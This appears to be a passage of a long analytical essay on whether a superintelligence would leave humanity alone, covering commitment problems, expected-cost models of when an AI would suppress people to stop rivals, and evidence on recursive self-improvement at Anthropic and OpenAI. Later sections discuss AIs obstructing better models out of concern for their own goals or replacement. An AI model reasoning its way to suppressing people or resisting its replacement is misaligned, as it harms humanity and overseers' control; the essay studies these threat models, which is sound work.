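Thompson's answer would be comparative advantage, the principle that even a producer who is better at everything can gain by trading. A superintelligence might leave zinc to people because it could do more valuable work elsewhere. Yudkowsky accepts the principle and gives an example in which trade saves a more productive country one hour of work and a less productive country five. But the example only works if the weaker party survives and keeps its land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many were slaughtered because their work was worth less than their feed.

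Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns this into a general limit. Let θ be the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it could produce without people. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most the remaining fraction, 1 − θ, of all resources in return for their cooperation. Let x be the share that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. Exchange can protect that standard of living only while

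x < 1 − θ.

AI can help people by making their resources go further. If it made resources ten times as productive in human hands, people in Mohseni's model would need only a tenth as many, and exchange could protect people until the AI was 90% independent. This assumes that a tenth of the resources would also be enough to keep human workers and institutions going. If the AI were fully independent, people would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce with all the resources to stay protected. Competition between AIs can increase what people receive up to the limit, but it cannot raise the limit.

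Thompson's restraints therefore protect people from a superintelligence that needs them, whereas separation concerns one that does not. He considers a self-sufficient superintelligence too, and suggests that people might pay it to reduce the damage its projects cause, but it is hard to see what they could pay with. An autocrat who taxes people indefinitely also does not leave them alone, although living under one is far better than extinction.

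Mohseni accepts one way that an AI and people could separate peacefully, which is for the AI to get everything it wants without taking anything people have. This is possible if its aims are satiable, meaning that past some point more resources are of no use to it. An AI with insatiable aims would want human resources too.

### The commitment problem

Even a superintelligence that wanted nothing from Earth might see people as a threat, because they could build a second one with different goals. MIRI calls this "competition for control". If the first had an easy way to remove all rivals permanently, it would probably take it. mkualquiera, however, expected interference only if people tried to build a superintelligence to serve the human economy.

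People could promise not to build one, but the superintelligence would have to believe them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explains why such promises fail. War is costly, so there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, yet rational states sometimes do not reach it. One reason he gives is the commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one of them would have an incentive to break it later.

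He gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a dead victim can't retaliate.

The same problem can lead a declining state to attack a rising one. Even if the declining state doesn't expect an invasion, it may fear the terms it will have to accept once the other side is stronger. Before 1914, Russia might have liked to promise Austria and Germany that it would show restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held a stronger Russia to that promise.

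After a separation, people would be in something like Russia's position. They would know that superintelligence was possible and would still have diseases to cure, so a second superintelligence that stayed to help them might seem worth almost any risk. Yudkowsky's story of the AI in the woods applies here too, because the makers of a superintelligence that leaves would see it as a failed product. The promise would also have to bind every government and company, including those founded a century later by people who never agreed to it.

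Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that commitment problems are especially likely between people and AI, partly because AI capabilities can jump suddenly. He is writing about AGI with broadly human abilities, but a superintelligence watching from a distance would face the same kind of jump if a permitted AGI became a rival.

The superintelligence's own promises have the same defect. mkualquiera wanted both sides to make commitments in advance, but the superintelligence would be gaining power during the transition, and nobody could later hold it to its word. Mohseni observes that any mechanism for enforcing its promises must bind something that may be able to outthink the enforcers. The best time to set up such a mechanism is while people still have leverage, before the separation it is supposed to protect.

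### When suppression would pay

A small model shows how much trust the no-rival condition would demand. Let p be the chance that people build a rival if the superintelligence does nothing, L its loss if they do, and c the cost of suppressing them. Assume that suppression always works and that the superintelligence minimises its expected cost. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, so it suppresses people when

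pL > c,

and tolerates them when p is below c/L. If a rival would cost it 1,000 times as much as suppression, it tolerates people only when p is below 0.1%.

That standard is demanding because p covers the whole future rather than a single year. An annual chance of one in 100,000 adds up to about 0.1% over a century.

The threat of a rival can also outweigh a superintelligence's concern for people, even when that concern is enough to make it leave Earth its sunlight. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance of a rival that would take half of the superintelligence's income. The expected loss is then about 1,100 times what it would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. A superintelligence that cared just enough to give up the sunlight would still act against the rival, though it would have some reason to choose a gentle method. In the model, any value it places on people's welfare or freedom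 raises c.

Two considerations make toleration more likely. The first is the size of L, which depends on the superintelligence's lead. After a century of growth in space, it might regard a newcomer in a data centre on Earth as a nuisance, and mkualquiera's relaxed view makes most sense in that case. If its lead were only six months, it could lose nearly everything. This is another reason to think the early period would be the most dangerous.

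The other is that it could watch and wait. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people will try to build a rival, and the superintelligence would catch 99.5% of attempts in time to stop them with a loss of c. If L is still 1,000 times c, its expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (0.995c + 0.005 × 1,000c), or about 0.6c, which is less than the loss from acting now. If it would catch only 99%, the expected loss from waiting rises to about 1.1c, and immediate suppression is better. Both figures leave out the resources needed for surveillance. A superintelligence would probably be very good at surveillance, but with these numbers it would have to be nearly perfect for waiting to be the better choice.

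Suppression would not have to involve killing anyone. The superintelligence could destroy the most advanced chip factories, shut down large data centres and delete every copy of the AGI that people were using. It might also delete restricted AGI, if it thought people could remove the restriction. But a superintelligence with no concern for people would choose whatever was easiest and most certain to work, and policing eight billion people indefinitely may be neither.

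This is a problem for Mohseni's recommendation that people preserve their ability to make AI worse off, because it is the only leverage they will have once AI no longer needs them. The ability to build a rival gives people such leverage, but it also raises p. It deters a superintelligence only if the superintelligence cannot destroy it first, which is unlikely given how much more capable than people the superintelligence would be.

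### Verified limits

If promises are not credible, people could make a rival harder to build and let the superintelligence see that they had done so. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to give away or limit its new strength, because this may save it from attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014) find in *Known Unknowns* that peace prevails when a state's decision to arm is perfectly transparent, because the threat of a preventive war deters it from arming. If the state can arm in secret, its adversary may strike without conclusive evidence that it is doing so.

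In the model above, limits that cut p from 1% to 0.05% would reduce the expected loss from tolerating people from 10c to 0.5c, and the superintelligence would no longer gain by suppressing them. The limits would have to make a rival difficult to build as well as illegal. If a few engineers could free an AGI from its restrictions in a week, p would stay high however sincerely everyone obeyed the law. A superintelligence might therefore tolerate tool AI but not restricted AGI, and that limit would be stricter than P4.

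Such a peace would still rest on a threat. The superintelligence could inspect what people were doing, but they could hardly check whether it was keeping its own promises. Limits on AGI would also not reduce the superintelligence's demand for energy and materials, so it might take the sunlight even if it were satisfied that people would never build a rival. If people can make such limits work at all, they would gain much more by adopting them before the first superintelligence exists, when the limits could stop anyone from building it.

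## Does general AI lead to superintelligence by improving itself?

The scope of those limits would depend on P3, the premise that AGI able to improve itself would eventually produce a superintelligence. I. J. Good's 1965 argument supports a similar claim, and he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Good's argument starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone, while P3 starts with AGI that only matches skilled people. This difference probably doesn't matter much, because skilled people have been improving AI for decades. AGI able to do their jobs could continue that work, with as many copies as its owners could pay to run.

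A more serious problem is that machines could keep improving their successors forever without getting very far. Suppose one machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. The improvement never stops, but no machine is ever more than about 21% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) raises this objection to Good's argument. Self-improvement need not lead to an explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if part of the process can't keep up with the rest.

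### Four degrees of automation

AI already helps to build better AI, so the question is how much of the work it does. There are roughly four degrees:

- Assistance: a researcher asks a chatbot for a piece of code and pastes it into a program.
- Delegation: AI agents write most of the code and run most of the experiments, but people decide what each experiment should be.
- Direction: people choose the problem and judge the final result, and AI does everything in between.
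- Closed loop: AI also chooses the problems, and it trains and tests its successor without people.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says that writers use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Some count any contribution AI makes to improving AI, while others require faster-than-exponential growth or a process that runs without people. Here, the term refers only to the closed loop.

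Anthropic said it was somewhere between delegation and direction in mid-2026. Its engineers could give Claude a goal without specifying a method, and its agents could hand hours of work to other agents. But Claude was still much worse than people at choosing goals.

Automating more AI research does not necessarily make progress accelerate. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a reproduction number for AI, similar to the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. The number depends on how strong the feedback from AI to AI research is relative to how fast further progress becomes harder. When it is above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one development cycle to the next. This can happen without AI reaching any particular level of capability, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up. Progress can also be rapid while the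 number is below 1.

A company that plans to let AGI improve itself for a while and then stop it short of superintelligence can't safely wait for visible acceleration, because the improvements might have started compounding some time earlier.

### Automated research without a self-modifying agent

Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that an intelligence explosion does not require a single agent that rewrites its own code. Developers can automate the tasks of AI development separately. For example, one system might propose network designs, another write the training code, another prepare the data and another test the results. None of these systems alters itself or pursues anything beyond its task, but together they produce better AI, including better versions of themselves.

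Drexler considered this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He thought self-modifying agents had no natural role in it, and that by the time they appeared, the world would probably already have general capabilities at a superintelligent level.

AI research has since developed partly as he expected. At Anthropic, Claude writes code, an automated reviewer checks it for bugs before engineers merge it, and groups of agents run experiments in parallel. No single agent is rewriting itself. But these systems are mostly copies of the same general model, so the automation of AI research has so far relied on AI becoming more general rather than on a collection of narrow services.

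If Drexler is right, banning AGI agents would not be enough to prevent superintelligence. A company could obey the ban and still build a superintelligence by automating its research with systems that each do one job under human direction. P3 would then be true but incomplete, because AGI agents would not be the only route to superintelligence. A law would have to cover automated AI research by any kind of system.

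Drexler also argued that people could guide and monitor this research from outside its central loop without slowing it down. That would help safety, because a company would lose little by keeping people in charge. But a rule requiring human oversight would then not necessarily slow the research.

### When the loop speeds up

Better AI can do more research, but further improvements also become harder to find. Economists describe the balance between these two effects with a growth equation:

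dA/dt = E^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of the software, meaning how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power, and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as the software gets better.

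While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire staff and buy computers. Once AI does it all, E rises with A. In the simplest case E = A, so that software twice as good does twice as much research. Substituting A for E and dividing by A gives the growth rate of the software:

(dA/dt)/A = A^(λ−β).

This rises as the software improves only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Roughly, r is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of research effort.

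Small differences in r have large effects. Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 39 months | 182 months |

At r = 1.2, the equation gives an unlimited number of doublings within about 46 months. That is physically impossible, so something the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of chips, would have to slow the process before then.

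The bottom row matters for P3, which is only the claim that superintelligence would arrive eventually. When r is below 1, progress slows but does not stop. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better whether they take three years or fifteen. Unless the software reaches a limit, r mainly determines how much warning people would have.

#### Estimates of r

Over a period of steady progress, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take most of their figures from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI. Each year, the computing power needed for a given level of capability fell to about a third, while the number of researchers and the compute available for experiments each roughly tripled. That gives an r of about 1, which is the boundary.

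However, r alone cannot show whether progress would sustain its own acceleration, because software twice as good may not do exactly twice as much research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate how much research effort would have to increase for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores. Doubling the software's efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and they find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point increased research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

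Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude multiplied their output by about four, and the index had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but appears to be strengthening.

Better data could easily change this conclusion. One estimate they cite is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure and no other change, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, r is lower.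 They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The calculation shows what researchers need to measure, but it can't rule out acceleration.

On the index, ten doublings of software efficiency would add about 45 points, nearly three times the gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to turn AGI into a superintelligence, but it would be a very large improvement.

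### Compute and other bottlenecks

Researchers also need to run experiments, which require chips. According to one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs. If a company gained a million automated researchers but no additional chips, most of their ideas would have to wait to be tested.

How much this would matter depends on how well clever planning can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of an economic model to the data, and the results diverged. This is not much evidence, and none of the four companies had anything like a million automated researchers.

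Some algorithms may also be worth using only in very large models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding that progress in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year, but made frontier models about 2.5 times as efficient. If the best ideas work only at large scale, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would eventually run out of useful ideas.

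Progress might also stall if AI could improve only part of the process. Suppose that training has two necessary stages, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that stage, training would still need half as much as before. If people still had to do a tenth of the research and AI did the rest instantly, the research would go only ten times as fast. Anthropic has already run into a mild version of this problem. As Claude wrote more code, the people reviewing it became a bottleneck.

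A shortage of data could have the same effect, particularly for abilities that people can't test automatically. Political resistance could also slow the supply of compute. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

These limits may not be permanent. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, although factories and power stations take years to build. METR's researchers do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Bottlenecks are therefore a good reason to doubt that AGI would become a superintelligence within weeks, but a weaker reason to doubt that it ever would.

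### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence about AI-driven AI research comes from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes, and also that a typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

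METR (2026) worked out what an eightfold increase in code would imply if the code were as good as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model gives an overall gain of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. The gain in useful output would be smaller if the new code is longer or worse than the old.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very unlikely and guesses, with low confidence, 1.55 times. Using that guess in the calculation above would reduce the gain per ECI point from 9% to less than 3%, far below the threshold.

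Such surveys warrant caution. METR (2026) found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Controlled trials are more reliable, but they have been hard to keep current. In a trial from early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI (METR, 2026). A later trial suggested that AI had begun to save developers time, but METR considered the new data very weak evidence because lower pay had changed who took part and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

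#### Tests of Claude's research ability

Anthropic gives each new model the same test of research engineering. The model receives code for training a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so this result doesn't mean that Claude can make Anthropic's real training 52 times faster. But on a well-defined task like this, Claude went from roughly human performance to far beyond it in less than a year.

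Another test concerned judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the answer with the researcher's choice. The copy preferred the answer from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of the comparisons, and the answer from Mythos Preview in 64% in April 2026.

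Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had done badly, so these percentages do not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative, though it was measured only on Anthropic's sessions, with an Anthropic model as the judge.

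In a third experiment, Anthropic asked Claude agents to study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. This is an example of direction, because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, while the agents designed all the experiments and did nearly everything else.

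#### METR's assessment

Anthropic has an interest in its own results, so an outside investigation is more credible. In November 2026, METR published one after eleven weeks inside the company. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

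According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

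The figures apply only to well-specified tasks. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's progress therefore seems to have roughly doubled in speed before AI could improve itself without people.

Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That would be important evidence against the objections above, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of several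 specific bottlenecks.

The speed-up has another possible explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a LessWrong writer started in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast that year, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic's progress sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, so it may have got the same benefit later. If so, the speed-up is a one-off gain from a new training method rather than the start of a feedback loop. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but its guess of 80% rests partly on evidence that the public can't see, so it is difficult to judge which explanation is better.

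Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, divides the self-improvement loop into three links. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he writes that METR's findings make the first link look much stronger than he had thought, but the second only slightly stronger. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks but does not test the more moderate view that a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

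### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has published data that seem to show a much sharper acceleration. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts unseen text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed figures for 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss, expressed as the logarithm of a measure called perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. Since February it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

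The steep fall might be the result of OpenAI catching up, as the LessWrong user gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026). It therefore doesn't establish that AI research is now going seven times as fast. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated human research and a large stock of unused computing power within a few months. If this explanation is right, the fall should end once OpenAI has worked through the backlog.

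Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Broader measures of capability do not show the same break in the trend. In December, METR researchers hypothesized that this is because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

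The loss data therefore fit a strong feedback loop but are not good evidence for one. If the loss keeps falling at the new rate for another year or two, the catch-up explanation will be much harder to defend.

### Whether success on tests amounts to research

The writer Eryk Salvaggio doubts that any of these measurements show AI improving itself. He argues that people do a great deal of the work described as self-improvement. An automated loop needs a signal of whether a change is an improvement, and somebody has to choose that signal. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer, and developers have trained recent models heavily on such tasks. Success on them does not establish that AI can decide what is worth trying.

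Salvaggio describes a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents received research questions from human papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and draw conclusions, and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed badly at the research. They kept using approaches that were clearly failing and made poor use of feedback. Salvaggio compares a loop of such agents to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which only amplifies noise. He thinks the agents need more varied input than copies of one model can give each other.

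This seems to conflict with the experiment in which Anthropic's Claude agents did four times as well as two researchers. The results probably differ because the Claude agents had a score to improve, so they could tell whether an idea had worked, while the agents in the other study had to decide what would count as an answer. Much AI research has a score, such as training speed or loss, which is why it is easier to automate than history or law.

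Anthropic responds to such objections by arguing that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, and Anthropic says Claude is good at that. Even if Claude never learned to choose problems well, Anthropic argues, each person could direct much more work than before. This is a reasonable argument that AI could speed up research, but it describes people directing AI, and a process that depends on human judgement can go only as fast as people can make those judgements.

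Cunningham and colleagues make the objection more precise by distinguishing narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, and use that skill to get even better at it, without improving as quickly at management, medicine or other work that is hard to check. Self-improvement would then accelerate without soon producing a superintelligence, which by definition far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. But they note that this narrow self-improvement might lead to a way for models to learn from much less data, in which case progress would spread to everything else.

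### Forecasts

People who study the same evidence disagree about how soon this might happen. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030. He says in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have given a much later date.

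Ege Erdil expects slower progress than Daniel Kokotajlo. In a debate in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

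Recent forecasts have tended to be too low. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and professional-level "superforecasters" said 8%. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These low forecasts are a reason to take early dates seriously, but a one-off gain from better training methods, which would not continue, would also have surprised these forecasters.

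The difference between Kokotajlo and Erdil matters less for P3 than it might seem, because 2040 is still "sooner or later", although fourteen years would give people much more time than one year to solve alignment or agree on limits. To reject P3, someone would have to argue that AI progress will stop somewhere between the level of a skilled person and superintelligence, even with machines doing the research. A lasting limit on compute or data could stop it there, as could a ceiling on what software can achieve. But there is no particular reason such a ceiling would lie just above the ability of skilled people, and AI is already well beyond them in several fields. P3 is therefore probably true if nobody intervenes, though the evidence for a sudden explosion is much weaker than the evidence for eventual superintelligence.

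### Could AGI be unable to do AI research?

P3 would be less of a problem if people could build AI that was general in every other way but couldn't do AI research. Such a system would not strictly be AGI as defined here, but it could still do most of what people want from AGI, such as drafting contracts, diagnosing illnesses and designing engines.

A general AI that can't do AI research is conceivable, but it would be hard to build and to keep that way. AI research requires programming, statistics, reading papers, designing experiments and noticing when a result looks wrong, and a system would need the same skills to do good research in chemistry or medicine. Anthropic expects AI that can automate its own development to be able to transfer those skills to the rest of science. Skills learned in other sciences should also transfer to AI research.

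Leaving machine learning out of the training data probably wouldn't stop a general AI from learning it later. Physicists regularly move into machine learning after some months of study, and a system with the general ability of a skilled person could presumably do the same from a textbook. To prevent this, its developers would have to stop it from learning new subjects, which would make it much less general, or keep it away from the relevant books and code for as long as they used it, which would be a form of containment.

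The opposite imbalance seems more likely. AI research has more tasks that can be scored automatically than most professions do, so AI may become excellent at it while remaining mediocre at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty. A company could then have a system that fell short of AGI but could do most of the work of building it. A ban that applied only once AI was fully general might come too late.

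However, an AGI that knew exactly how to build a successor would still be unable to do so without access to the enormous amount of computing power needed to train a frontier model. In practice, restricted AGI would therefore be AGI that knew how to improve itself but did not, either because it was unwilling or because people denied it the means.

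## Could AGI refuse to build a successor, or stop others from building one?

If AGI were unwilling to build a successor, people would not have to rely on denying it the means to do so. Some writers think this unwillingness could arise without anyone designing it. Others have proposed using AGI to stop everyone else from building a superintelligence, which would also give people a reason to build AGI.

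### The successor as a threat to its maker

*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from If Anyone Builds It, states the usual view: "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will", because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. But a more capable successor with different goals could be a disaster for the AI that built it.

The economist Joshua Gans made an early version of this argument. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines an economy in which the strong can take whatever they like from the weak. People's strength runs from 0 to 1, and a person of strength s owns resources f(s). An AI that wants to make paperclips starts with no strength but can acquire strength y at a cost of c(y). It chooses y to maximise

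∫₀^y f(s) ds − c(y).

The integral is the total the AI can take from people weaker than itself. If getting slightly stronger always gains the AI more than it gives up, it keeps getting stronger until it is stronger than everyone and takes everything.

Gans then assumes that an AI can gain strength only by switching on a separate AI that specialises in gaining it. The specialist would seek power for its own sake and would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources too. The paperclip AI has the same problem controlling the specialist that people have controlling AI. It foresees losing its resources and never switches the specialist on.

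Gans accepts that the result fails if an AI can improve itself directly and keep its original goals. The result also has less bearing on P3 than it first appears to. The paperclip AI in the model refuses to create specialists in power, but it does create specialists in research, because it expects it can withhold resources from them. An AI could therefore refuse everything Gans says it would refuse and still build better and better AI researchers.

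The legal scholar Peter Salib does not rely on the assumption about specialists. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an AI would have reason to fear an improved version of itself, that it would probably recognise this danger before being able to remove it, and that AIs could together resist an arms race. "Fear" is a metaphor here, meaning only that the system would act as if it had such a reason.

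In his example, a paper-clip AI (AI1) builds a more powerful system (AI2) to collect steel. AI2 starts dismantling the computers AI1 runs on, and destroys AI1 when AI1 tries to interfere. Giving both systems the same goal can still lead to conflict. If AI1 copies its own objective into AI2, and that objective rewards each system only for the paper clips it makes itself, AI2 gains nothing from AI1's production and the two compete for metal.

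AI1 could instead arrange for both AIs to be rewarded for the same objective. Salib thinks this would fail too, because an AI may learn a goal that was only correlated with reward during training. AI1 might have learned to value bending metal, while AI2 discovers that casting paper clips is faster and learns to value casting. AI2 makes more paper clips, but to AI1 it is wasting metal that could have been bent. Researchers have seen such mistakes in simple systems. They rewarded one AI for opening chests in a game with more chests than keys. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

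AI1 would face the same risk if it retrained itself instead of building a separate system, since the retrained version might no longer care about bending. However, an AI can become more capable without new training, for example by running on faster chips, or by making copies of itself and deleting them after each task. Salib replies that copies might compete with one another, that large groups often behave in ways their members did not intend, and that an AI building its own chip factory would attract attention. These replies seem weak when the steps are small. Copies that last an hour have little time to become rivals, and an AI company would be willing to buy the chips itself. AGI might get well past human level using only changes it considered safe.

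### Whether to take the gamble

An AI that recognised the danger of building a successor might still build one. *AI and the paperclip problem or economist solves control*, a reply to Gans on LessWrong, points out that a paperclip AI could make a modest number of paperclips in its factory or an astronomical number through a successor that shared its goal. If the numbers were a billion and 10^20, and the AI wanted only to make as many as possible, it would accept any chance of success above one in a hundred billion. It also can't leave the problem to others who share its values, as people can, because it knows that nobody else will build a paperclip maximiser.

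It could also wait until it knew how to align a successor. Let p be the chance that a successor built now would share its goals, and q the chance that the AI will still be running when it has solved alignment. If a successor built then would be certain to share its goals, and the delay itself costs little, waiting is better when

q > p.

For a commercial model, q could be very low, because companies keep replacing their models. An AI with a 5% chance of lasting long enough would do better to gamble on a successor now if it thought this had a 10% chance of success. Salib mentions replacement as a further reason for AIs to obstruct the development of better models, but it also gives them a reason to build a successor sooner.

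The argument requires an AI to have some lasting goal that a successor could frustrate, but not to value its own survival. An AI might willingly give way to a successor that was certain to pursue the same goals. A system whose only goal is to finish the program it is working on has no reason to care what goals a later model has.

### Which ability comes first

Whether an AI refuses also depends on its abilities. Salib considers three: improving itself, seeing the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version with its current goals. These abilities could appear in six orders.

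| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
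| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib's ratings are not entirely consistent. In the fourth and fifth rows, the AI can already see the risk and align a successor by the time it can build one, so it would go ahead at once in both cases, yet Salib rates one as low danger and the other as high. The danger depends mostly on whether an AI that can build a successor can also align it and, if it can't, whether it understands the risk well enough to stop.

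Salib thinks the third row is by far the most likely. To improve itself deliberately, an AI would have to understand that it has goals and that a better system might pursue different ones, which is most of what it needs to see the risk. It would also need advanced skill in machine learning. Salib expects the ability to solve alignment to come last, because only a few of the many ways to build a capable AI produce an aligned one. People fit this pattern, since most can follow the argument about AI risk, few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

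The AI would have reason to hold back only until it could align a successor with its own goals, which need not include anything people want. Salib accepts that people would have to race the AI to solve alignment first, but thinks they would have a fair chance because the problem is about equally hard for both sides.

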